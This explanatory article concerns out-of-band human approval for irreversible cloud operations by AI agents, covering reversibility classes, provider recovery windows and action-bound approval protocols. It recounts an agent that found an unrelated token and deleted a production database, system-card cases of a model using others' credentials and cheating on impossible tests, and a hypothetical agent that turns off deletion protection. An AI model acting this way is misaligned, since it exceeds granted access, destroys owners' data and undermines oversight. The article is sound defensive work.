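# Out-of-band human approval for irreversible cloud operations by AI agents

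## Agents with cloud credentials and the case for a separate human approval

Out-of-band human approval is a security control in which a platform holds a drastic instruction, such as one to delete a database, until a person confirms it on a separate device, over a channel that the requester does not control. Many banks use a similar control for large transfers, which the customer orders on a website and confirms on a phone.

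Separate human approval matters more now because of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, commands and interfaces. Software companies let agents work in the cloud, on computers and storage the companies rent from a provider. An agent that can manage this storage can often also delete it, as one did in April 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

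The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it was using were not the right ones. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and according to Crane, nobody there knew it could also delete storage.

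The agent then sent Railway a single web request containing the token, the volume's ID and the volumeDelete operation. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without requiring confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Headlines called this a confession. As Live Science noted in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The evidence for the request itself is stronger, because Railway later published the same command.

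On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored its data from the newest backup Crane could reach, which was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, called this a "30-plus-hour outage", which is slightly inaccurate because the service was running again when Crane posted, though with three months of records missing.

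Those records were recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described a restoration within 30 minutes of the two making contact on Sunday, after the data had been missing for about two days. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer is back "with all their data". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry, lists "significant data loss" and omits the recovery, but the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page includes it.

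Crane and Railway also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that they were deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps further "disaster backups" off-site for every customer, and that the deletion only made backups look unavailable on screen. Both accounts may be accurate about what each side could see. But no customer could have counted on Railway to restore the data. Eleven days earlier, in the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had asked for help after deleting a production volume with the same call. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made by hand in Railway's web dashboard.

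Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), but nobody has to approve anything before the delay ends. Crane had asked for something stronger: "Destructive operations must require confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent." The post's examples are typing the volume's name, out-of-band approval, SMS and email, and some are weaker than others. An agent that has a volume's ID can probably look up its name and type it, and an agent that can read the mailbox can use an emailed code. Only a confirmation that reaches a person on a device the agent can't access meets Crane's demand as worded.

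### How an agent comes to hold the keys

A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves a caller's right to access a system. A developer may put a token in an agent's settings, or the agent may run on the developer's laptop in a session where the developer has already signed in. The agent may also find a credential that someone left where it could read it, as happened at PocketOS.

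Anthropic had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 do this. The company's *System Card*, published in February 2026, describes a case in which the model was asked to propose a code change on GitHub but had not been signed in. Instead of asking the user to sign in, the model searched an internal system and used an access token it found there, knowing the token belonged to someone else. In another case, it took a Slack token from the computer it was running on and posted a message in a public channel from its user's account.

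A platform that receives a valid token generally cannot tell who or what sent it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's system honoured the PocketOS request just as it would have honoured an engineer's command or an automated deployment script. For this reason, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns against long-lived, shared or badly protected tokens, and against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access.

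Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that the PocketOS token had the widest scope available. Those limits controlled where a token worked, not what it could do there. In August 2026 the accepted answer in a forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, was still that Railway had no read-only tokens. A token for managing a live service's web domains has to reach the live environment, so even a token limited to that environment could have deleted a disk there.

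The interface the agent called belongs to the control plane, the part of a cloud through which customers create, change and delete resources. The data and programs on those resources are separate from it. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost data to a delete command run inside the database and asked for the same recovery PocketOS got. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios" because the PocketOS deletion was an infrastructure event, for which Railway had a snapshot. An approval rule on the control plane is limited in the same way, since it can stop the deletion of a disk but not a command that empties the database on that disk.

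### What a second factor proves

NIST, the US standards institute, bases authentication on proof that someone possesses one or more secrets. Anyone who copies a password or token can use it, so a second factor adds a proof of identity that is harder to copy, such as a one-time code from a phone app. The code shows that whoever typed it could see the phone a moment before.

A hardware security key goes further because it signs a challenge from the platform only when a person touches it. The private cryptographic key it signs with never leaves the device. Software on a laptop can prompt for the touch but cannot supply it. Hardware keys also resist phishing, since they will not produce a valid response for a fake website. A NIST draft, quoted in The CyberWire's *NIST on phishing resistance* (2023), describes this protection as working "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

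That is a great strength when someone is signing in, but it does not carry over to approving a deletion. The key proves that a person was present and touched it, but not that they read the request.

### Requests and constraints

Crane writes that Cursor's system prompt, the text a vendor places before every conversation, and PocketOS's own project rules were both meant to prevent this. The rule the agent quoted afterwards concerns destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, so read literally it did not cover cloud storage. Better wording might have helped, but the rule would still have been only one of many inputs affecting what the model did.

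In Anthropic's tests, instructions changed Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour but did not reliably prevent misconduct. On coding problems that were impossible by design, the model cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% of the time when the prompt told it not to. When it operated a computer through the screen, it kept using unapproved workarounds even where the system prompt discouraged them. It was more careful than its predecessor about destructive actions, in tests that included scenarios about wiping data volumes. One incident is not enough to estimate how often the remaining failures occur, but even a rare failure is expensive when it affects a production database.

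A constraint differs from an instruction because something other than the model checks the action and can refuse it. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. But a Claude Code rule against a command matches the command's text, and Anthropic warns that it won't catch the same program invoked in another form. A rule on Railway's servers, which perform the deletion, applies however the agent phrases its command and whichever laptop it runs on.

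Crane writes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and calls for enforcement in the token system and in the code that handles destructive operations. The August 2026 forum answer instead recommended custom instructions telling the agent to ask first, after explaining that read-only tokens did not exist.

The simplest constraint is to withhold the permission altogether. Railway has a project role, Editor, whose holders can deploy software but cannot delete services. This works well until something needs to be deleted. A human gate is meant for that situation. It is a rule that lets the agent request an operation but prevents the platform from running it until a person has approved it out of band.

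### Three checks that people call human approval

Many products involve a human somewhere in the process, in arrangements that are easy to confuse. The PocketOS request is a useful test of each.

Coding agents commonly show a permission prompt in their own window. Claude Code displays the command it is about to run and lets the user approve it, reject it, or, often, approve similar commands in future as well. The user can also choose a mode that skips the prompts. The agent's own program runs this check without informing the cloud provider, so any other program with the same token can act without triggering the prompt.

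Railway has long offered a second factor at sign-in, which protects the account. When it introduced the feature in *Changelog #0037* (2021), it promised that no destructive action could then go ahead without two-factor verification. But according to Railway's *Two-Factor Authentication Enforcement*, access by API token "remains valid without 2FA". The PocketOS agent had a token, so it didn't need to sign in. The result might well have been the same if the agent had been working in a session that a person had opened with a second factor, because that kind of approval is session-bound, meaning that one check allows every permitted action until the session ends. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a related danger, in which a system checks permissions once at start-up and an attacker later exploits the stale "allow".

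Railway's command-line tool only partly separates human approval from the command. If the account uses two-factor authentication, deleting a project requires a fresh one-time code, which the user types into the same window as the command. An agent working in that window could ask its user for the code. The phone displays the six digits without showing which project or action they will authorise.

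Out-of-band approval of a single operation closes both gaps. NIST uses the term "out-of-band" for a short-lived secret that the verifier sends independently to a person's device. Here the message must also state what the person is agreeing to. The platform holds the delete request and shows the approver the operation and the resource on a device that the agent cannot operate. The approval is action-bound, meaning it is valid only for that one deletion of that volume, which requires some care in the cryptography. The agent can then use its token to request the deletion but not to complete it.

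### The claim and its conditions

Under this proposal, agents act freely on anything their owners can undo, and a person must approve everything else. The line between the two is the reversibility boundary. This rule is appealing because it applies equally to a confused agent, a thief with a stolen token and a faulty script, so the platform does not have to judge anyone's intentions. It is also more permissive than official advice. The six agencies would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* they want human approval for high-impact actions. Taking a busy service offline for an hour is high-impact but reversible, so it would need approval under the agencies' advice but not under this proposal.

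For the boundary to work, four conditions have to hold, and the events at Railway put each of them in some doubt.

Requiring separate approval for irreversible operations means someone must be able to identify them in advance. Railway users could undo a volume deletion for 48 hours if they made it from the dashboard, but not if they made it through the API. Support staff called the API deletion permanent, but the company reversed one less than two weeks later. Recovery can also come too late, as when data restored on Sunday was no use at a rental counter on Saturday. In practice, an operation is irreversible if the owner cannot restore what it destroyed soon enough and at a cost they can bear.

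The platform has to enforce the approval requirement on every route to the operation. Railway had built a delayed delete, but the agent reached the volume through an older endpoint that lacked it.

Approval only helps if the approver notices a bad request. The customer who posted as antjanlaban was trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and, by their own account, deleted the wrong one. A confirmation request would have gone to the person who had just made the mistake, and they might well have approved it unless it clearly showed which volume held the production data.

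People also have to tolerate the delays that approval causes. Railway exempted API tokens from its two-factor rule so that automated workflows would keep running without interruption. A company whose nightly clean-up job waits at 3 a.m. for someone to touch a security key has the same reason to turn off the approval requirement.

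## Which cloud operations cannot be undone

To identify irreversible operations in advance, a team needs to classify what an agent can do. Researchers who study AI agents mostly sort actions into three classes. An action is reversible if another action can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if nothing can restore that state but another action can offset the first, as a refund offsets a mistaken charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

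These classes are hard to apply to a cloud account because the owner's chance of recovery depends on the provider, the settings and what the agent has already done.

### Definitions and a ratio

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally defines three classes of action. A reversible action has an inverse that returns the world to its previous state, as unsetting a flag does after it has been set. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a follow-up action can leave matters in an acceptable state. The paper's examples are an email, which the sender can correct with another email, and a ticket booking, which the buyer can cancel for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion of unique data that has no backup.

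Zhai and colleagues put actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, in a fourth class, which they call idempotent. Programmers usually use that word for any operation that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Deleting a file is idempotent in the usual sense, so a tool documented as idempotent is not necessarily safe.

From these classes they build a ratio for how much of a task *T* an agent could roll back:

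ρ(*T*) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for *T*

Suppose an agent has ten tools, of which six only read, two make reversible changes, one sends email and one deletes databases. Eight of the ten do nothing irreversible, so the agent's ratio is 0.8. Anyone can calculate this from the list of tools alone, before the agent starts.

Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. That follows if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but an agent may well read a hundred files for each one it deletes. The ratio also gives every tool the same weight. If the agent above gained ten more tools for reading, its ratio would rise to 0.9, but it could still delete databases just as easily. The ratio may help predict how well an agent can adapt when its user revises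 a task midway, which is the paper's subject, but a team deciding which calls to hold for approval needs to know the class of each one.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree on how to classify sending an email. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensable, as Zhai and colleagues do, because the sender can follow it with a cancellation. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts sending an email as irreversible. It uses only two classes and calls an effect reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot (a copy of the data at one moment). By that standard, deleting a file from someone else's server is also irreversible, even if the server's owner keeps a copy.

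*Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system save a snapshot before anything destructive, and concludes that "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." It makes an exception for external effects and recommends human approval for those that are irreversible. This argument is persuasive for files and databases, as long as the snapshot succeeds and the agent can't reach it. It is less persuasive for deleting the snapshots themselves, which is also within the system's control.

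*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action by how hard they are to undo. It grades moving funds as irreversible, along with changes to permissions or infrastructure, including the deployment of new software to a live service. Engineers often restore the previous version of their software, but a faulty version at a bank may have made payments before anyone replaced it, and restoring the old version would not retrieve the money. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences. For example, reverting a file on a laptop does not retract a release that customers have already downloaded.

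Part of the disagreement is about who must be able to undo the action. When deciding which actions need human approval, it makes sense to consider whether the owner can undo them. If an administrator can reverse a deletion in ten minutes, the platform has little reason to wake somebody up to approve it, even if the agent could not reverse it alone.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from R0 for actions with no effect to R4 for irreversible ones. The class just below irreversible covers actions whose recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The paper also sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever performed the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log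 may record what an agent changed, but that alone does not meet the second or third requirement.

They labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible, so a gate based on these labels would cover more than half of those 203. The labels are drafts, though, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched, while 67 were higher and six lower. The sample overrepresented the middle classes, where disagreement seems more likely, so agreement may be higher across the full set. Even so, two rounds of rating by the scheme's creators differed on about half the sample, so a platform should not rely on such labels without checking them.

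Researchers also differ over cost, since almost anything is reversible with enough time and money. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures reversibility against a recovery budget, *k*, instead of treating it as yes or no. An action is weakly reversible within *k* if, whatever its outcome, some possible route back to the earlier state costs at most *k*. It is strongly reversible within *k* if a recovery plan is guaranteed to restore that state for at most *k*.

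Their example is a shopping agent whose actions each cost 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within 1, because one further action always returns the agent to where it was. To reverse an order that hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the cost to 12. But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back, so the agent could have to search any number of times, and no budget guarantees success. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent consult a person whenever an action has no acceptable strong bound. The distinction between guaranteed and possible reversal is useful in the cloud, where providers sometimes offer a recovery without promising that it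 will work.

### What happens after the call

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a storage service called S3, which keeps files, or "objects", in containers called buckets. A bucket's owner can turn on versioning, so that S3 keeps the old copy when an object changes. According to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*, an ordinary delete request in a versioned bucket only adds a delete marker that hides the object, and deleting the marker restores the object. In an unversioned bucket, the same request deletes the object permanently.

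In a versioned S3 bucket, a delete request that names a version of an object permanently deletes that version. If the bucket's owner has turned on MFA Delete, the caller must also supply a valid code. The same operation without a version ID only hides the object. A single request can cover up to 1,000 objects. AWS has separate permissions for the two uses, so a team can let an agent hide objects without letting it delete versions.

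A caller who deletes a database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, chooses whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups that RDS makes on a schedule (AWS, *Deleting a DB instance*). The final snapshot does not expire, but the automated backups expire after the retention period that the database had when it was deleted. If the caller declines both, the owner has only any manual snapshots or backups in another region that already existed.

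After that, the owner can only ask AWS for help. AWS advises customers to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Another AWS page, *DeleteDBInstance*, states that nobody can cancel or revert a deletion once it begins, and does not mention support. In Canonaco and colleagues' terms, this is weak reversibility at best. PocketOS was in roughly the same position with Railway, and a team shouldn't count on being as lucky.

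Deleting an encryption key is more dangerous. Cloud services commonly encrypt stored data, and deleting the key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable, including the backups. Providers therefore delay the deletion. AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but an authorized user can cancel the deletion until the period ends.

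Google Cloud also waits 30 days by default before destroying a key version. According to its *Key version states*, customers can choose a delay from 24 hours to 120 days, but only when they create the key, and keys that hold only imported material can have no delay. An agent that creates a key may therefore choose how much time people will have to restore it, unless the organization has set a minimum. Some sample code in Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* still has comments giving the delay as 24 hours, although the text above it gives the default as 30 days, so an agent that relied on the comments would get the default wrong.

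Azure, Microsoft's cloud, stores keys in containers called key vaults. A deleted vault stays recoverable for 90 days by default, or as few as 7 if its creator chose that, and customers can't turn this off. But customers can purge a deleted vault, which destroys it permanently before that period ends. A setting called purge protection prevents this, but it is off by default. With the default settings, an agent with permission to delete and purge vaults can permanently destroy one in two calls.

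A Google customer who imported a key from outside and kept the original can import it again and read the data after the imported copy is destroyed. On AWS this fails for symmetric keys, which use the same secret to encrypt and decrypt, because AWS ties each piece of encrypted data to one particular key record.

A waiting period also helps only if someone notices the problem before it ends. AWS warns that after someone schedules a key for deletion, a service may keep working for a while because it already holds an unlocked data key, a secondary key that encrypts the data. The service fails when it next needs the main key. For a key used by a quarterly process, Google suggests disabling the key and waiting for the process to finish before destroying it. Otherwise, a 30-day waiting period could start and end between two runs.

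Customers can also recover whole projects and accounts for a limited time. Google has long allowed customers 30 days to restore a project they have shut down, although some of its contents, including files in Cloud Storage, can disappear sooner. AWS has long let customers reopen a closed account within 90 days. While the account is closed, its encryption keys are inaccessible, so encrypted copies elsewhere that depend on those keys may be useless.

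| Operation | Immediate effect | Default recovery window | What can defeat recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an object in a versioned S3 bucket | A marker hides the object | No fixed limit | Deleting the old version, or a rule that expires it |
| Delete an object in an unversioned S3 bucket | Permanent loss | None | No copy elsewhere |
| Delete one version of an S3 object | Permanent loss of that version | None | No copy elsewhere |
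| Delete an RDS database with a final snapshot | The database goes and the snapshot stays | No fixed limit | Deleting the snapshot or destroying its key |
| Delete an RDS database without a final snapshot, keeping automated backups | The database goes and the backups stay | The retention period already set | Expiry, or deleting the backups |
| Delete an RDS database, keeping neither | The database and its automated backups in that region go | None guaranteed; AWS Support may help for up to six days | No manual snapshot or copy in another region |
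| Schedule an AWS key for deletion | The key stops working | 30 days (7 to 30) | A shorter period, chosen by the caller |
| Schedule a Google key version for destruction | The key version stops working | 30 days (usually 24 hours to 120 days) | A shorter period, chosen by the key's creator |
| Delete an Azure key vault | The vault becomes unavailable | 90 days (7 to 90) | A purge, if purge protection is off |
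| Shut down a Google Cloud project | Its services stop | 30 days | Earlier loss of some contents |
| Close an AWS account | Its services and keys become inaccessible | 90 days | Missing the deadline for reopening |

### Why the word "delete" is a poor guide

A gate that held every operation with "delete" in its name would delay many harmless operations and miss some of the worst ones. Deleting a server, for example, is often routine, because its data sits on a separate disk and engineers can build a replacement from a saved configuration.

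Overwriting a file in an unversioned bucket cannot be undone. An agent that uploads a new file under an existing name destroys the old one, just as if it had deleted it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* sensibly puts deleting, overwriting and truncating in a single category.

Changing a setting can cause data to be deleted later. An S3 lifecycle rule automatically removes objects once they reach a certain age, and it can permanently remove old versions as well. If an agent shortens that age from a year to a day, S3 will delete the objects even though the agent never issued a delete request. AWS therefore recommends that customers who want to prevent deletion restrict permission to change lifecycle rules as well as permission to delete objects.

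Destroying an encryption key can do more damage than deleting any one server, because a single key may protect many databases and their backups. Google Cloud warns that in some cases, losing a key causes the resources it encrypts to be permanently deleted. Destroying a key can also affect data created later. Some keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that decrypts. AWS warns that after it deletes the private key, people with the public key can keep encrypting messages that nobody can ever decrypt, and they get no error.

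Other operations destroy nothing but still cannot be undone. If an agent makes a private storage bucket public and a stranger copies a password from it, making the bucket private again does not retrieve the copy. Changing the password compensates for some of the harm, but there is no equivalent step for a customer's medical record. A narrow reading of Zhai and colleagues' definition would still count the action as reversible, because the bucket's setting can be restored exactly. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. A settled payment is similar because getting the money back depends on the recipient.

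A tool's label is not much better than its name as a guide to whether its effects can be undone. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own labels for 481 tools. An approval gate that followed the developers' marks would have let through 20 tools that Waghmare and Sufi's labels would hold, and held 41 that their labels would let through. Their labels are drafts, so some of these disagreements may be their own mistakes, but marking a tool "destructive" is evidently not the same as saying its effects are irreversible.

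Even reading can be dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks, and in 29 runs they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for every write would have caught 18 of these actions. A rule that also depended on what the agent had read earlier would have caught all 29, but it caught the other 11 only because it counted web requests as a way for data to leak out. These were a small, selected group of runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so catching all 29 means little, but the 11 missed actions show how a rule about changing data can overlook the release of data.

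### How two recoverable steps become final

The harm an operation does also depends on circumstances that its name doesn't show. If a company keeps an independent backup, meaning one that survives the loss of the original and that the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete, it may recover from the deletion of a database in an afternoon. Without such a backup, the same call may put the company out of business. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted.

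Restoring a backup also loses any changes made after it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a small scale by having software edit a file, adding a later edit by someone else, and then restoring the saved original. The file returned to its starting state, and the later edit was lost in every case. A merge that removed only the software's change preserved the other person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve edits to the same line. Similarly, a shop that restores last night's database snapshot loses today's orders unless someone can rebuild them from other records.

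Whether an operation can be undone can depend mainly on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a company runs its orders database on RDS, with two manual snapshots and a week of automated backups, and asks an agent to cut the cloud bill. AWS charges for manual snapshots, so the agent deletes them. A reviewer might think the deletion is recoverable, since the database is still running and someone can take a new snapshot.

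The agent then sees that nobody has used the database for several days. The shop is closed for a holiday, but the agent concludes that the company no longer needs the database. The RDS deletion protection setting blocks deletion while it is on. The agent turns it off with a single change that causes no outage and that anyone could reverse. It then deletes the database, declining both the final snapshot and the automated backups to save money. The company's manual snapshots are already gone, so it can only ask AWS Support for help, and Support may not be able to recover the data. A reviewer who knew that the company kept manual snapshots, but not that they were gone, might have thought this deletion was recoverable too.

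The same loss can happen in the opposite order. An agent deletes the database but takes a final snapshot, so the data can still be recovered. A month later, another agent finds a snapshot that belongs to no running database and deletes it as waste. If the company requires approval only for database deletions, a person approves the recoverable deletion but is never asked about the one that destroys the data. Automated backups are just as exposed. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, someone using the web console must type "delete me" before removing one, while someone using the command line identifies the backup by the database it came from.

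Automatic checks can miss such combinations. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that existing policy engines, the programs that decide whether to allow a request, judge each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. They can therefore allow a series of requests whose combined effect nobody would have permitted.

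*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that comes closer to solving this. It scores each action from 0 (irreversible) to 1, and gives a sequence the lowest score of any of its steps. If deleting a snapshot and deleting a database each score 0.9, the pair also scores 0.9, which is above the 0.80 that the system requires. The people who write its rules can avoid this by making a score conditional, for example by specifying that deleting a database is reversible only while a snapshot exists. The score would then fall to 0 once the agent had removed the snapshots, but the rule writers have to think of that condition. The tested version also does not fully simulate what each step will leave behind, so it might pass both deletions if the agent proposed them together.

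A simpler solution is to require approval for the step that removes a means of recovery. The company could let its agent delete a database without approval only if the same request takes a final snapshot, and require approval for deleting any snapshot or backup. The agent would then need a person's approval before deleting the last copy, whatever the order of its deletions. The platform would not need a record of earlier requests, because each request would contain enough information to apply the rule.

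This rule has gaps. RDS can't take a final snapshot of a failed database, so an agent would always need a person's approval to delete one. A final snapshot also preserves only what the database contains at that moment, so if an agent has already emptied the tables, the snapshot won't include their data. Destroying the key that encrypts the snapshots makes them all unusable without deleting any, so that needs approval too.

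Besides deleting backups, an agent can remove a means of recovery by shortening a retention period, turning off versioning or deletion protection, purging an Azure vault, destroying a key or closing the account that holds the copies. Approval need not cover the routine expiry of old backups under a policy that people have already agreed to, which would otherwise produce requests every night. Some providers also offer backup locks that nobody can shorten, and where a team uses these, the agent cannot delete the locked backups early.

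### A test for each operation

Before letting an agent perform an operation alone, a team can ask five questions about it.

1. **Can anyone restore the earlier state?** This has to include work that people have added since, and anything outsiders may have seen or received.
2. **Who can do it?** An administrator at the company is a good answer. A provider's support team that might be able to help is not.
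3. **How fast?** The team should compare the time with how long the business can manage without the data, and with how long the mistake might take to notice.
4. **At what cost?** The relevant figure is the worst plausible one, including staff time and lost records.
5. **Does the operation remove a means of recovery?** If so, it needs approval even when the answers to the other questions are reassuring, because those answers may depend on the thing it removes.

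If the team doesn't know whether an operation can be undone, it should treat it as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do with any call that their software doesn't recognize. Often the only way to find out is to try a restoration and time it. The team will also have to check again when settings change, since an agent can safely delete objects in a versioned bucket only until somebody suspends versioning.

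The test can also help identify a safer operation. Scheduling a key for deletion fails the test despite the 30-day window, because the key is itself a means of recovery. Disabling the key blocks its use in much the same way, but an administrator can enable it again at any time. AWS and Google both recommend disabling a key when customers are unsure whether they still need it. If the company can tolerate a possible outage, an agent could disable the key on its own and leave the deletion to a person.

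## How an approval is tied to one specific action

A person who approves a deletion agrees to what they read on a screen, but the platform deletes whatever is listed in its own records. The approval means little unless the two match. Engineers can ensure that they match by reducing the request to a short code, which the approver's security key then signs.

### One deletion from request to log

Suppose an agent has copied a shop's order records to a new volume and now requests to delete the old one, orders-old. The platform requires approval to delete a volume, and the approver is an engineer named Maya. The request goes through eight steps.

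1. The agent sends the delete request with its own token. The platform checks that the agent may ask for this, then holds the request. At Railway the token alone was enough to complete the deletion, so nobody had a chance to stop it.
2. The platform fixes the exact parameters in a record that the agent can't edit. The record gives the operation, the volume's permanent ID, what will happen to its backups, who asked, and when the request expires. Without it, the agent might get approval to delete orders-old and then send a command that deletes orders-live. The ID matters because somebody could give the name orders-old to a different volume while the request is waiting.
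3. The platform adds a random number, called a nonce, to the record and computes a hash of both. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Changing anything in the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second record with the same one. Without the nonce, two requests with the same details would share a hash, and Maya's signature on one would also fit the other.
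4. The platform sends the details to Maya's phone, having chosen Maya from a list that the agent can't change. An agent that could choose the approver might pick an account it controls.
5. Maya reads the details and decides. The message tells her when the volume last received data. If that was two minutes ago, the shop is probably still using it and she should refuse. A message that only asked her to approve request 4821 would give her nothing to judge. If she doesn't answer, the request expires. Otherwise she might come across it a week later, when the volume held something else.
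6. To approve, Maya touches her security key, which signs a challenge containing the hash. If she only had to click a button on a web page, an agent controlling her browser could click it for her.
7. The platform checks the signature using the public key it has on file for Maya. It also checks that the hash matches its saved record and that the request hasn't expired. Without these checks, it might accept a signature from the wrong person or from a different request.
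8. The platform marks the approval as used, runs the operation from its saved record and logs the result. Reusing an approval to delete one named volume is often harmless, because the volume has already gone. But an approval to delete "the oldest snapshot" would remove a different snapshot each time.

The hash covers the request but not the circumstances that made it safe. Maya may approve the deletion at noon because the volume has a recent snapshot. If another agent deletes that snapshot at 12:05, the approval will still be valid at 12:10, and a platform that runs the deletion then will destroy the last copy of the data. To prevent this, the platform could include the snapshot's ID in the record and check that the snapshot still exists just before deleting the volume.

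### Getting the request to the approver

An existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), covers much of the communication with Maya. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard, which is designed for situations where a person deals with a service on one device and approves on another. For example, a call centre can use it to confirm who is calling, and a shopper can use it to authorize a payment at a till from their own phone.

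The program that needs approval, called the client, sends a request to an identity provider, a service that verifies people's identities for other services. The request identifies the person with a hint, such as an email address or phone number. The provider immediately replies with a request ID and an expiry time, then contacts the person on their own device. Meanwhile, the client either checks for the result every few seconds or waits for a notification. If the person agrees, the provider issues an access token, which the client can present to the service that does the work. If the person refuses or takes too long, the client gets an error.

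CIBA provides the separate device, the expiry and a way to refuse. Only the client that made the request can use the request ID, which stops working once it has been exchanged for a token. But the client also supplies the hint that identifies the approver, so an agent acting as the client would choose its own approver. The platform could avoid this by making the CIBA request itself. If the agent makes the request, the platform has to check afterwards that the person who approved the action was entitled to do so.

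CIBA also doesn't require the client to describe the action. The client may attach a short "binding message", such as Fernandez and colleagues' example, W4SCT, which appears on both devices to show the person that they are part of the same request. Maya could tell from a matching code that the prompt on her phone came from this request, but not which volume she was about to lose.

Another standard adds the description. OAuth, the widely used system for granting access through tokens, normally expresses a permission as a "scope", a brief label such as "read profile". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field for structured details, which can express a request such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. The field can be part of a CIBA request. A platform could use it for Maya's volume like this:

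```
{
  "type": "volume_deletion",
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "identifier": "vol-4821",
  "locations": ["https://cloud.example/volumes"]
}
```

The identity provider must reject any request with unknown fields. It must also pass the approved details to the server that will act on them, so that the server can enforce them. Lodderstedt and colleagues also tell clients to protect the details against tampering and swapping when the details' integrity matters, for instance by signing the request.

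In this format, a request that lists several values covers every combination of them. For example, a request with two actions and two locations covers four operations, though a hurried approver might see only two. If each approval is meant to cover one action, the platform should reject requests with more than one value in a field.

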